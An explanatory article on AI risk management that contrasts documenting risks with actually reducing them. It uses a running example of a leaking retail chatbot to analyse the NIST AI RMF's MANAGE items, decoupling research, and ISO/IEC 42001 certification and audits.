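# Recording risks and reducing them in AI risk management frameworks

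## The difference between recording a risk and reducing it

An AI risk management framework is a set of steps for identifying, recording, responding to and monitoring the harms that an organisation's AI systems could cause, whether it builds or uses them. Public bodies publish some frameworks, such as the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Standards organisations publish others, such as ISO/IEC 42001, against which a company can be certified. The leading AI companies also write their own. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated such a framework in 2025, and noted that most AI risk management initiatives remain voluntary.

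Organisations that follow these frameworks produce many documents, such as registers, policies, assessments and test reports. An organisation can complete these documents without changing its AI systems, so completing them does not necessarily make the systems less harmful.

### From register entry to working fix

ISO's *Risk management* (2018), the standard known as ISO 31000, sets out the usual risk management cycle in its general form. An organisation identifies its risks, analyses how likely and how severe each one is, evaluates which need attention, treats those and monitors the result. Treatment includes both selecting a response and implementing it. The standard covers recording and reporting in a separate clause, so it distinguishes recording a risk from treating it.

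Suppose a retailer puts a customer-service chatbot on its website and connects it to the order database so that customers can ask where their parcels are. An employee types in a stranger's order number, and the chatbot answers with the stranger's name and home address. The employee enters the problem in the company's risk register, a list of identified risks with their ratings, owners and planned responses. The entry rates both likelihood and severity as high and names the head of customer service as the owner. Recording the problem doesn't change the chatbot, so customers are as exposed as they were the day before.

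The next step is risk treatment, which means choosing to avoid, reduce, transfer or accept a risk, and then carrying out that choice. The retailer could avoid the risk by disconnecting the chatbot from the database, transfer part of the cost to an insurer, or accept the risk and do nothing. Its managers decide to reduce the risk by letting the chatbot retrieve only the orders of the customer who has logged in. The decision remains a ticket in an engineer's queue for two weeks, until the engineer changes the database permissions so that a request for another customer's order returns nothing.

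The new permission is a control, a measure meant to reduce a risk. Controls can be technical, like this one, or administrative, like a rule that staff must check a caller's identity. They can also fail. The ISO 31000 definition, reproduced in the European Union Agency for Railways' glossary, includes a note that controls "may not always exert the intended or assumed modifying effect". So a tester repeats the original request with a few hundred variants and finds that the chatbot still quotes delivery notes, a free-text field in which couriers have typed addresses. The engineer closes that gap too. A thief with a customer's password can still read that customer's orders, and this risk that remains after treatment is called residual risk. Five months later, another team links the chatbot to the returns system, which holds its own copy of the addresses, and the chatbot leaks addresses again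 unless somebody is still testing it.

We can sort these events into documentation and remediation. Documentation is any record of a risk or of what an organisation plans to do about it, such as a register entry, a policy, an assessment or a system card (a report that a company publishes with an AI model, covering the model's tests, risks and safeguards). Remediation is a change to a system, its use or its surroundings that lowers the likelihood or severity of harm. It includes what many writers call mitigation. The retailer's risk passed through five stages, and a risk can stall at any of them.

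| Stage | What would show that a risk has reached it |
|---|---|
| Recorded | A dated entry that describes the risk |
| Response decided | A chosen treatment, with an owner and a deadline |
| Response implemented | The changed code, setting or working practice itself |
| Effect tested | An attempt to cause the harm again, compared with the result before the change |
| Effect holding in use | Repeated tests and incident counts after launch, through later changes to the system |

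Recording a risk and deciding how to respond to it produce only documentation. Harm can decrease only after someone implements the response, and nobody knows whether it has decreased until someone tests the effect.

*Bridging the Risk Gap* (Kutsch, Browning and Hall, 2014) examined 26 serious incidents in 19 information systems projects at 11 global computer services companies, all of which had complied with a risk management framework. The researchers asked project managers and key engineers to name the risks behind each incident, then traced how each risk had been handled beforehand. Of the 208 risks named, staff could have known about 204, and formal risk management had identified 192 of those. Of the identified risks, 34 dropped out at assessment and 44 were assessed but got no active response. In all, 90 of the 204 knowable risks (44%) went unmanaged, and only 12 of the 90 were missing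 from the record. One manager said the team had not responded because the risk "had not happened yet". Another described risk management as an administrative process in which people believe they are managing risk "as long as people feel there is a risk register somewhere".

The researchers chose these projects because something had gone wrong in them, and they relied on memories after the event, so 44% is not an estimate for projects in general. The other 114 risks contributed to incidents despite active management, so an implemented response can also fail. An overlapping group of researchers had reached a similar result a year earlier. In *Does risk matter*, Kutsch, Denyer and colleagues (2013) examined 21 information systems projects in 10 organisations, again working backwards from risks that had led to significant events. They report that in all but five projects, the manager had abandoned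 the prescribed process before carrying out any risk responses.

### If the document vanished

The vocabulary used in AI makes it easy to lose track of whether a risk has been reduced or only recorded. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025) defines a mitigation as an action that reduces the likelihood or impact of a risk, which is the same thing as remediation. It collects 831 measures from 13 frameworks and similar documents, and sorts them into classes that include "system documentation", "risk disclosure" and "governance disclosure". A technical record of a model can help lower risk, for instance if a hospital reads it and decides against using the model to set drug doses, but it is the hospital's decision that reduces the risk. Four of the 13 documents did not link their measures to particular risks, so a reader has to guess what each measure should reduce.

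To sort such cases, it helps to ask whether the expected harm would change if the document vanished and all else stayed the same. Expected harm is the likelihood of each harmful event multiplied by its severity, added up over all the events. Once the fix is in place, deleting the retailer's register entry would leave customers no worse off, whereas deleting the database permission would cause strangers' addresses to start leaking within hours.

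Formal acceptance is a legitimate form of risk treatment. The retailer's managers may sign a form stating that password theft is a tolerable risk, and they may well be right, because some fixes cost more than the harm they prevent. But the danger to customers is the same with or without the form. Every entry in a risk register can therefore be labelled "treated" even if nobody has changed the system.

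A warning to users is part of the product. If the chatbot's window displays "do not type card numbers here" and that line is removed, some people will type card numbers who otherwise would not have. The warning therefore reduces the risk as well as recording it, to the extent that it changes what users do. That effect may be very small, and somebody has to measure it. The warning would not address the retailer's original leak, because those addresses came from the database.

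Whether a staff procedure reduces risk depends on how people use it. Power (2016), in *The artefacts of risk management*, discusses the surgeon Atul Gawande's argument that well-designed checklists save lives in operating theatres and cockpits. Such a checklist is close at hand when the surgeon or pilot decides, and it makes up for imperfect memory, so some later operation would go worse without it. Deleting the same text from a folder that nobody opens would change nothing. A team that knows the steps by heart would work just as well on the day the file disappeared, but perhaps much worse a year later, after half its members had left. A test that removes the document therefore has to specify how long to wait for an effect.

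The hardest case is a published report that leads outsiders to demand a fix. Say the retailer discloses the leak, a newspaper covers it, and a regulator presses the company until it changes the permissions. Harm would then stay low even if the report vanished, though it would have stayed high if the report had never appeared. The report led to the fix but was not itself the fix, so anyone who wants to credit it with the reduction has to trace the fix back to it. This case also shows that the test is biased. Holding "all else" fixed includes holding readers' reactions fixed, so the test undervalues every document that is useful because of what people do after reading it.

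### The case for documentation

Recording risks has large, undervalued benefits. A company that knows of sixty faults but has only enough engineers to repair ten needs a list of all sixty to choose well. When the engineer who understands the delivery-notes leak resigns, the successor can work from the ticket. Regulators and customers can hardly challenge a decision that nobody recorded, and after a breach investigators need to know what the company had tested and when. An unrelated redesign may happen to remove an unrecorded risk, but people rarely fix one on purpose.

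Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, makes a deeper version of this argument. A risk has not happened yet, so people cannot see it or act on it until somebody represents it in a model, a map or a list. Before the 2008 financial crisis, analysts put enormous effort into representing the solvency of individual banks because they assumed that sound banks added up to a sound system. They did a poor job of representing how wholesale lending linked the banks, and one senior practitioner later called the crisis an "intellectual failure". The risk from those links barely reached the first of the five stages. Records also preserve lessons. Power points out that the wording of a safety checklist can usually be traced to investigations of earlier accidents.

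### How records come to stand in for fixes

Recording a risk takes less work than reducing it. The retailer's register entry took ten minutes. To fix the problem, an engineer had to change the permissions and a tester had to make a few hundred trial requests. The fix then needed a second repair, and the retesting has no end date. A register is also easier to check than a fix. An auditor can confirm in an afternoon that a register exists, that every risk has an owner and that the last review was recent. To confirm that the chatbot does not leak, the auditor needs access to the system, technical skill and a judgement about how many failed attempts to make it leak are enough. If a contract or certificate depends on what the auditor can readily see, a company can earn it by keeping a register, without reducing the risks listed there.

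The sociologists Meyer and Rowan described the general pattern in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), decades before anyone applied it to AI. They argued that organisations adopt many of their departments, policies and procedures because society regards them as marks of a properly run organisation. Adopting them brings legitimacy, which brings money and improves the odds of survival, whether or not the procedures work. Using an accepted technique, they wrote, "displays responsibility and avoids claims of negligence". When a procedure clashes with daily work, close inspection would expose the clash, so managers keep the formal structure, let staff work as they must, and stop looking hard at results. In one of their examples, hospitals try to ignore information on cure rates. Accrediting agencies and boards of trustees go along with this by taking credentials at face value. Meyer and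 Rowan called this separation of formal structure from daily work "decoupling".

Meyer and Rowan's paper offers theoretical propositions for others to test, and they take no position on whether decoupled organisations do worse in the long run. Staff who believe in the ceremony may try harder to make things work informally. Meyer and Rowan also expected decoupling mainly where outsiders find results hard to judge. They observed that customers and governments can inspect a car, but that a high school graduate is harder to discredit. The retailer's leak is like the car, because anyone can check for it by typing in an order number. The risk that a model will help somebody build a weapon is much more like the graduate, so the temptation to record it without reducing it should be stronger.

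A later paper, *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (Bromley and Powell, 2012), distinguishes policy–practice decoupling from means–ends decoupling. In policy–practice decoupling, an organisation adopts a policy but does not carry it out. Westphal and Zajac, in *Explaining institutional decoupling*, found this among large US corporations that adopted plans to buy back their own shares, at a time of outside pressure to show control over management, and then left the plans largely symbolic. In means–ends decoupling, the organisation carries out the policy faithfully, but the policy has little to do with the goal. The retailer would be in this position if it filtered card numbers out of every chatbot reply while the chatbot went on giving out addresses.

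On the five-stage scale, policy–practice decoupling stops a risk's progress between decision and implementation, and means–ends decoupling stops it between implementation and effect. An audit that only checks whether the filter is running will catch a company that never installed it, but will pass a company whose filter runs perfectly and protects nobody. Bromley and Powell think means–ends decoupling is now the more prevalent and consequential kind, because outside pressure pushes organisations to carry out their policies. They expect it to lead to complicated internal structures and perpetual reform, and to divert resources from core goals.

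Both gaps can occur with a single practice, such as strategic planning. Bromley, Hwang and Powell (2012), in *Decoupling revisited*, interviewed the leaders of 200 non-profit organisations in the San Francisco Bay Area, 93 of which had a strategic plan or were writing their first. Some plans never affected daily work because the organisation lacked the will or capacity to carry them out. Others became routine but were only loosely connected to the organisation's purpose. *Symbolic pressures and the subtle dynamics of the institutional game*, a theoretical paper, argues that policymakers often promote a practice while tacitly expecting organisations to adopt it only ceremonially.

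Fear of blame can lead people to record risks rather than reduce them, even when cost is not a factor. Power (2004), in *The Risk Management of Everything*, separates primary risk, the harm itself, from secondary risk, the damage to the reputation and finances of whoever was supposed to prevent it. For an auditor, the primary risk is that a company's accounts are materially wrong, and the secondary risk is a lawsuit or a damaged reputation. Power argued that from the mid-1990s professions, companies and governments put a growing share of their effort into secondary risk, with more attention to process and to "auditable trails of documentation". This is rational for each individual, because a manager who can prove they followed the procedure is safer after a disaster than one who used good judgement but kept no notes. The result can be useless to everyone else. University references, for example,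 grew so bland that employers began paying consultants to investigate applicants. Power's lecture relies on examples and a reading of old trade magazines that Power called impressionistic, so it explains how fear of blame can have this effect but doesn't measure how often it does.

Sincere people can also fool themselves. In *MIS and Illusions of Control*, a discussion paper on management information systems, Drummond (2011) uses the example of high-level risk registers to argue that managers come to mistake the representation for the reality. A register may give senior staff a feeling of control over matters it covers only in part, even though a diligently kept one should in theory remove most unpleasant surprises.

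Risk registers are especially prone to this because they serve two purposes. Power places them on the boundary between managing a risk and accounting for one's performance to others, and notes that many studies find people building defensible audit trails that may increase overall risk. The two purposes call for different wording. "We have not tested this in any language but English" would be very useful to the retailer's engineer, but after a breach a claimant's lawyer could use it as evidence against whoever wrote it.

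## The NIST AI Risk Management Framework

NIST released version 1.0 of its framework on 26 January 2023, after three public workshops and two drafts. Congress had asked for it in a 2020 law. NIST's overview page, *AI Risk Management Framework*, describes the framework as intended for voluntary use. NIST does not certify organisations that follow it, so when an organisation says it is "aligned" with the framework, that is usually its own assessment.

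The core of the framework is a list of 72 short statements called subcategories, each describing something that should be true of a well-run organisation. NIST sorts them under four functions called GOVERN, MAP, MEASURE and MANAGE. Under GOVERN, the retailer whose chatbot gave out strangers' addresses would decide who answers for the chatbot and train them. Under MAP, it would work out who uses the chatbot, for what, and what could go wrong. Under MEASURE, it would test how often the chatbot reveals an address, and under MANAGE, it would choose a response to the leak and carry it out. GOVERN applies throughout the other three functions. NIST expects most users to begin with MAP, continue to MEASURE or MANAGE, and then repeat the cycle for as long as the system is in use.

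NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) sets out the four functions in full and states that the actions "do not constitute a checklist". Organisations may adopt all of the subcategories or only some, so two companies can both use the framework in good faith while doing very different amounts of work.

### Additions and revisions up to late 2026

NIST has mostly extended the framework through profiles, which apply it to a particular technology or industry. The Generative AI Profile of 26 July 2024 covers systems that produce text, images and other content. It helps organisations identify the risks unique to these systems and proposes actions they can choose from to suit their goals and priorities. A profile for operators of critical infrastructure is at a much earlier stage. *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), the concept note for it, came out in April 2026.

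NIST is revising the framework, but *AI RMF 1.0* (2023) remains the published version. The White House AI Action Plan of July 2025 told the agency to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. That would affect items such as GOVERN 3.1, which calls for a diverse team to inform decisions. No item under MANAGE mentions any of those subjects, so there is no reason to expect the instruction to change how the framework handles remediation.

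NIST's other recent work focuses more on testing and incident response. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes a service that grades AI models' performance in selected areas. NIST also took comments until 6 October 2026 on TEVV-Athlon, a draft method for evaluating AI systems (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation). A November bulletin, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), announced a report on a workshop with more than 400 participants. It listed monitoring, evidence collection and a clearer division of responsibilities among the areas for future work. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", a term NIST has been adopting in place of "AI" since a presidential order of 29 September 2026.

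### The thirteen items under MANAGE

Any reduction in risk should happen under MANAGE. *Framing the Risk Management Framework*, by the US advocacy group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), describes the function as the active steps an organisation should take to mitigate risks. The wording of the thirteen subcategories only partly supports that description. The table shows the furthest of the five stages that each subcategory guarantees if an organisation does the least that would literally satisfy its wording.

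| Item | What the organisation does | Furthest stage guaranteed | Would a document alone be enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | Decides whether the system meets its purpose and should go ahead | Response decided | Yes, a signed decision |
| 1.2 | Ranks documented risks for treatment | Recorded, with a priority | Yes, a ranked list |
| 1.3 | Develops, plans and documents responses to high-priority risks | Response decided | Yes, a treatment plan |
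| 1.4 | Documents residual risks to buyers and end users | Recorded | Yes, a list |
| 2.1 | Takes into account the resources needed and any non-AI alternatives | Response decided | Yes, a memo comparing options |
| 2.2 | Applies mechanisms that sustain the value of deployed systems | Response implemented, though perhaps not to any risk | No |
| 2.3 | Follows procedures to respond to a newly identified risk | Response implemented | Only until such a risk appears |
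| 2.4 | Has and applies the means to supersede, disengage or deactivate a misbehaving system | Response implemented | No |
| 3.1 | Monitors third-party resources and applies risk controls | Response implemented | No |
| 3.2 | Monitors the pre-trained models it builds on | None by itself, though monitoring can reveal whether an effect holds | No |
| 4.1 | Carries out plans for monitoring after launch, including user feedback, override and incident response | Response implemented | No |
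| 4.2 | Builds measurable improvement activities into system updates | Response implemented | No |
| 4.3 | Tells affected people about incidents and follows its response processes | Response implemented | Only until an incident occurs |

A document alone could satisfy five of the thirteen subcategories in the framework's Manage function. It could also satisfy two more until something goes wrong. The remaining six call for continuing activity. None of the thirteen calls for a test of whether a response reduced the risk.

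The five paper items include all four under MANAGE 1, the group that deals with risks the organisation has already found. The group's heading is more demanding than the items under it. The heading states that risks are "prioritized, responded to, and managed", but item 1.3 requires only that responses are "developed, planned, and documented". Item 1.3 also lists acceptance as an option, so a company could meet it by writing a careful plan to accept every risk.

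Item 2.1 is the only one of the thirteen that mentions reducing the magnitude or likelihood of harm. It calls for the organisation to take resources and alternatives "into account" for that purpose. The retailer's managers would meet the item if they compared the chatbot with an ordinary order-tracking page, noted that the page would leak less and still kept the chatbot.

ISO 31000 treats implementation as part of risk treatment, whereas the introduction to NIST's MANAGE function describes treatment as a set of plans for handling incidents, recovering from them and telling people about them. Item 1.4 defines residual risk as the sum of all unmitigated risks, so a company can list a risk as residual without having tried to reduce it.

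Item 2.4 is much harder to satisfy with documents alone. The mechanisms must be "in place and applied", and the people responsible must understand their part. The retailer would need a working switch that cuts the chatbot off from the order database, and an employee with the authority to use it. But the item doesn't require a drill, so the retailer could learn only in an emergency that the chatbot can still reach addresses through the returns system.

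Some of the other active items call for monitoring a system rather than changing it. Under item 3.2, a company monitors models obtained from others, but the item doesn't specify what the company should do if one gets worse. Item 4.2 refers to "measurable activities" for improvement, so a company could count the feedback sessions it held before each update without checking whether the updated system did less harm.

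### Where the framework calls for testing

The word "documented" is far more common in MAP and MEASURE than in MANAGE. It describes a result in 15 of the 18 subcategories under MAP, 14 of the 22 under MEASURE and 4 of the 13 under MANAGE. Under MAP 4.2, for example, the organisation identifies and documents its internal risk controls, whether or not they work.

The framework often asks organisations to do more than document risks. MEASURE 2.7 calls for an organisation to evaluate and document a system's security, and MEASURE 2.10 calls for it to examine and document privacy risk. But if a retailer's tester makes 300 trial requests to its chatbot, gets 30 strangers' addresses and records the result, the retailer has met MEASURE 2.10 without changing the chatbot. That is reasonable for one step in a cycle, because MAP and MEASURE are meant to inform decisions made in other steps. It becomes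 a problem when an organisation adopts only the steps that produce records, which the framework allows.

MEASURE also contains three items that fill gaps in MANAGE. Item 1.2 calls for regularly assessing whether existing controls are effective, and item 2.4 for monitoring the system in production. Item 2.6, the most demanding of the 72, calls for the system to be "demonstrated to be safe", for its residual risk to stay within the organisation's risk tolerance, and for it to be able to fail safely. An organisation that took these three items seriously would reach the fourth and fifth stages.

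The weak point is that the organisation sets its own risk tolerance under MAP 1.5. A retailer that decided to tolerate 50 leaked addresses a month would pass with 49. The roadmap accompanying the framework lists guidance on reasonable risk tolerances among the work NIST still hopes to do. Another gap is that MEASURE 1.1 lets an organisation merely document the risks it will not or cannot measure, which may well include the most serious ones.

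Outsiders also struggle to judge the tests that companies do report. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) scored 20 evaluation reports on advanced AI systems from 0 to 2 for how fully they disclosed various details. The average was 0.35 for the evaluators' access and resources, and 0.15 for how they were chosen and paid. These scores measure disclosure, not how well the evaluators ran the tests. The researchers also surveyed 21 governance frameworks, including NIST's, and found that most lacked guidance on rigorous reporting. A company can therefore document a test result that a customer or regulator cannot interpret.

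### Does the framework itself work?

NIST raised this question in the original document. NIST's *Effectiveness of the AI RMF* (2023) promises future evaluations of the framework, with "ways to measure bottom-line improvements in the trustworthiness of AI systems". The roadmap lists the task as a top priority but notes that the agency's involvement in any of its projects depends partly on resources. Nearly four years after the launch, NIST doesn't appear to have published such an evaluation. The new testing platform and the TEVV-Athlon draft concern AI systems, and neither compares organisations that use the framework with those that don't.

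NIST encourages users to check whether the framework has improved their ability to manage risks. It lists nine benefits they should expect, including better processes, clearer documentation, a stronger safety culture and more capacity for testing. Most of these could plausibly lead to fewer people being harmed, but the list does not include fewer or milder harms, so a company could find all nine benefits without knowing whether its customers were any safer.

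### What alignment earns

A company may hope that aligning with the AI RMF will help it win contracts. *NIST Publishes AI Risk Framework Profile for Critical Infrastructure*, a trade brief from Tech Jacks Solutions, asserts that NIST frameworks have a record of becoming procurement requirements, but that doesn't establish that buyers commonly demand the AI RMF. Buyers who do ask about it will learn more from specific questions. A supplier can truthfully claim alignment with only a few policies and a register, but it would need test results to answer a request for the evidence behind MEASURE 2.6.

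The legal benefits of following the framework are clearer, and they changed considerably in 2026. A Texas law that mentions the framework by name, House Bill 149 (Texas Legislature, 2025), took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the law firm Wiley's *Texas Responsible AI Governance Act Enacted*, a defendant is not liable for a violation that it discovers through certain means, including feedback from others, adversarial testing, and compliance with the latest version of NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised framework.

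On that summary, the Texas defence protects a company that finds its own violation, whether or not harm went down. There is good reason to offer this protection, since fear of liability can discourage a company from looking for faults or writing them down. The law also gives companies a chance to cure a violation before the state brings an enforcement action, and this second protection does require the company to fix the problem.

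Colorado nearly offered a stronger reward. Its 2024 AI Act would have required risk management programmes, which LawFuel reports had to align with NIST's framework or ISO/IEC 42001, and would have given companies affirmative defences against enforcement. On 14 May 2026, the governor signed a replacement, Senate Bill 26-189. Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026) confirms that the earlier act will never take effect. The new law drops the duty of reasonable care, risk programmes, annual impact assessments and affirmative defences, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*. It applies from 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it.

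Colorado has replaced the old defence with a 60-day right to cure violations, as the legal blog Byte Back (2026) explains. This seems to reward companies for fixing a violation rather than for following a framework, though the violation may be a missing document. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) describes the new duties as transparency, documentation and consumer rights. A company that had failed to send a required notice could cure the violation by sending it, without changing how its system makes decisions.

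### The claim that 69% of risks go unaddressed

*Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (2025) states in its abstract that the NIST framework "leaves 69.23% of identified risks unaddressed", the best-known figure against the framework. Five researchers read three documents line by line: NIST's framework, a data protection toolkit from the UK regulator, and ALTAI, a European self-assessment list for trustworthy AI. They logged as a concern every recommendation that could compromise security if implemented as written. Four industry experts then reviewed a subset of these concerns. The final list had 136 concerns, of which the text attributes 78 to NIST.

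Many of the NIST concerns are about vagueness. The researchers classed 32 as under-defined processes and 20 as ambiguous specifications. They note, for instance, that "acceptable limits" has no definition and "regular tracking" has no stated frequency. These observations are useful because the vaguer a requirement is, the more easily a company can meet it just by producing a document.

The percentage is the share of the auditors' own concerns that they considered serious. The auditors rated each concern for probability and severity, then divided the number rated high or extremely high by the total number of concerns. The calculation doesn't account for whether anyone had addressed a risk. A figure of 69.23% corresponds to 54 serious concerns out of 78. If the auditors had found 22 more flaws, all minor, the score would have fallen to 54%, making the framework look better even though they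 had found more flaws in it.

The paper's numbers are also inconsistent. Its breakdown for NIST lists 19 extremely high and 30 high concerns, which works out to 62.8%, but its discussion section gives 56.41%. One table assigns the 78 concerns to ALTAI and only 28 to NIST. The table that reports 69.23% labels the document as the NIST Playbook, a companion volume of suggested actions, rather than the framework.

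Even a consistent figure would describe only the text of the framework. The researchers assumed that organisations implement each document flawlessly and in isolation, and they did not examine any organisation's systems. A hospital that follows NIST's vague wording might be well protected because it also follows a strict security standard, while another might have a perfect standard and ignore it. The incidents chosen to illustrate NIST's gaps don't show how the framework performs in practice either. They include the 2015 data breach at the insurer Anthem and the 2020 theft of Clearview AI's client list, both of which happened before the framework existed. To learn whether gaps in the wording lead to harm, someone would have to compare outcomes at organisations that rely on the framework with outcomes at those that don't.

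### Reducing hazards without reducing harm

Even if the framework had no gaps and everyone followed it, risk management might still fail to reduce harm, because each organisation works on the part of the system it controls. The company that built the retailer's language model trains it to refuse requests for personal data, the retailer restricts the chatbot's permissions, and the courier firm encrypts its records. Each can show that it has made its own component less hazardous. But a man looking for his former partner could still phone the call centre and get her address from an employee with full access to the orders. No component test would catch this harm, because it comes from the way people and systems interact.

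On this view, developers managing AI risk too often start from a model or an output and look for what might go wrong with it, using technical tests that suit their staff. They would do better to start from the harm and work back to every point where somebody could prevent it. That might lead them to train call centre staff, or to seek advice from a domestic violence charity, before changing the model. Leaving companies to choose their own measures makes this less likely, since they tend to choose what fits their expertise and routines.

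NIST recognises the problem. Its framework describes AI systems as "inherently socio-technical", and several items call for feedback from affected communities. Defenders can also reply that NIST intended the framework to be "non-sector-specific, and use-case agnostic", so that an organisation of any size could apply it. A tool that ranks job applicants and one that reads X-rays have no common unit of harm, and a threshold that suited one would be meaningless for the other. Users, regulators who know the industry, or the people who write profiles must then choose the outcomes.

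The reply is convincing on thresholds, but it does not explain why MANAGE has no item on repeating the test that exposed a problem after an organisation makes a fix. A framework for all sectors could include that step and let each organisation choose the outcome to measure. The retailer would count leaked addresses, and the hospital would count missed tumours.

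## Certification to ISO/IEC 42001

Under ISO/IEC 42001, a company can have an outside auditor assess its work and earn a certificate to show customers, whereas a company that follows the NIST framework usually assesses itself. ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published the standard in December 2023 for organisations of any size that provide or use AI products. Certification is voluntary, but some buyers have begun to require it. Sigman (2025), who works for the certification firm Schellman, reports in *ISO 42001* that Microsoft requires the certificate from some suppliers with high-risk uses of AI.

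### What the certificate covers

ISO/IEC 42001 is a management-system standard, like ISO 9001 for quality and ISO/IEC 27001 for information security. A management system is the policies, objectives and processes an organisation uses to get the results it wants. The auditor checks this system, not the safety of any product. If the retailer with the leaking chatbot earned a certificate, its customers could infer that it has a process for finding and treating AI risks, but not that the chatbot keeps their addresses private.

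The rules for certifiers are meant to prevent this confusion. NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist from India's accreditation board for certifiers, reproduces many of them. Every certificate must state that it does not authorise labelling products, processes or services, and companies may not put the certification mark on a product or its packaging. ISO's *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (2025) explains that a company that wants a mark on its AI product needs a separate product certification scheme.

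A certificate may also cover only part of a company. According to the AIQI Consortium's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001*, the "organisation" that seeks certification can be a single department. A buyer therefore needs to check that the scope printed on the certificate includes the team that runs the product.

### From risk assessment to corrective action

The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024) is an identical national edition of ISO/IEC 42001. Under Clause 6.1, which covers planning, the organisation sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. It then follows the usual cycle of identifying, analysing and ranking risks, and must consider the consequences for individuals and societies as well as for itself.

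The organisation must also assess how the AI system's deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse could affect people and societies. It uses the results of this impact assessment in its risk assessment. In its risk assessment, the retailer might treat a leaked address as a privacy complaint and a possible fine. In an impact assessment, it should identify that the same leak could endanger a customer who is hiding from a violent former partner. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42005, gives guidance on impact assessments, and an audit team must include someone who knows that standard.

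To plan a treatment, the organisation chooses a response to each risk, works out which controls it needs, and compares them with a reference list in Annex A of the standard. It then writes a treatment plan and a statement of applicability, which lists the necessary controls and justifies each inclusion or exclusion. Designated managers approve the plan and accept the residual risk. The risk has then reached only the second of the five stages, a decided response.

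Clause 8 requires the organisation to implement the plan, monitor whether its controls are effective, and consider corrective action if they are not. Clause 9 adds internal audits and regular reviews by top management to check whether the management system meets the organisation's own requirements and the standard's, and whether it works in practice.

A nonconformity is a failure to meet a requirement. Under clause 10.2, the organisation must correct it, deal with the consequences, look for the cause and for similar problems elsewhere, take any action needed to prevent it recurring, and review whether that action worked. A late management review would be a nonconformity even if it harmed nobody. Harm can also occur without a nonconformity. For example, the retailer's chatbot could leak an address even if managers had properly assessed and accepted that risk.

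### Who judges whether a treatment works

Whether certification rewards reducing risks depends mostly on clause 8.3. It requires the organisation to implement its treatment plan and "verify its effectiveness". If a treatment is ineffective, the organisation must review it and update the plan. None of the thirteen items in NIST's MANAGE function requires as much. On the five-stage scale, clause 8.3 calls for the fourth stage, a tested effect, and the monitoring in clause 8.1 comes close to the fifth.

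The organisation does the verifying itself, and under clause 9.1 it chooses what to measure, how and when. The outside auditor judges whether it has met these requirements. The standard defines effectiveness as the extent to which "planned activities are realized and planned results are achieved". The retailer would have to look for leaks if it had planned to stop the chatbot from revealing addresses, but if it had planned only to train 40 employees, it could argue that the treatment was effective once all 40 had finished the course.

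A company that tests for the right harm can still choose an easy test. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) uses published benchmark results to follow one risk, the leakage of personal data, from its definition to a grade. The benchmark placed email addresses in the text given to an early version of GPT-4, then measured how often the model revealed them. The model revealed none when it had no example of a disclosure to imitate, but it revealed them in 51% of trials after one example and in 84% after three.

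A company that ran only the easiest of these tests could truthfully record a perfect result. Averaging the three would give 45%, which hides that the model resists an attacker who makes little effort but fails badly against one who tries slightly harder. Galdon Clavell and colleagues therefore grade the risk by its worst result. They work for Eticas, an AI auditing company, and the model they tested is several generations old. Their figures are useful mainly for showing how much a verdict of "effective" depends on the test.

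### The 38 controls in Annex A

The 38 controls in Annex A fall into nine groups, ranging from AI policy to dealings with suppliers. An organisation doesn't have to use them all and can add its own. The table sorts the controls by what their wording requires.

| What the control requires | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Documenting something, in two cases after assessing it | 21 | Document the computing resources that the AI system uses |
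| Documenting something and also acting on it | 4 | Set requirements for data quality and ensure that the data meet them |
| Setting up roles, reviews or processes | 7 | Divide responsibilities among the organisation, its suppliers and its customers |
| Informing people or letting them report problems | 4 | Give outsiders a way to report adverse impacts |
| Controlling the system in use | 2 | Keep event logs while the system is running |

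Of the 38 controls, 25 require the organisation to document something. The list includes no specific technical safeguards, such as a filter on incoming messages or a cap on what a chatbot can do without human approval. An organisation could add such safeguards as additional controls, and its risk assessment may well show that it needs them.

The guidance in Annex B is more concrete. It suggests acceptable error rates, criteria a system must meet before release, plans for returning to an earlier version, and human reviewers with the authority to override the system. Organisations must consider this guidance but don't have to justify leaving any of it out of their statement of applicability.

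ISO/IEC 42001 is deliberately general, as is NIST's framework. Before the standard came out, the Standards Council of Canada ran a pilot that assessed organisations' management systems alongside individual AI products. Sartoretto (2025), in *Pilot-First Pathway to AI Management Systems Accreditation Readiness*, reports as a key lesson that the standard is "intentionally general" and that in higher-risk settings a sector scheme should add testable criteria and rules for sampling. Food safety programmes already add such criteria and rules.

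### How the audit works

The company chooses a certifier and pays for the audit. To be certified by NSAI, Ireland's national standards body, a company first requests a quotation. NSAI bases the audit time on the number of employees involved in the AI life cycle, then adjusts it for factors such as complex systems, sensitive uses and reliance on third parties.

The audit has two stages. In stage 1, the auditor reviews the policies, scope and design of the management system to see whether the company is ready for a full audit. Sigman estimates that this takes one or two days. In stage 2, auditors interview staff, watch processes and collect evidence that the company has implemented its management system and the Annex A controls it chose. This stage usually takes one to three weeks, depending on the scope.

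When an auditor finds a nonconformity, the company investigates the cause and takes corrective action. The auditor can explain the finding but may not recommend a specific solution, because the certifier would then be auditing its own advice. If necessary, the certifier schedules extra time to evaluate the corrective action. According to Sigman, the certifier issues the certificate once the company has properly addressed and corrected any nonconformities.

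The certificate lasts three years. The certifier returns for a surveillance audit in each of the first two years and a full recertification audit in the third. Surveillance audits are shorter and concentrate on clauses 8 to 10, which cover operation, evaluation and improvement, and on a sample of the Annex A controls.

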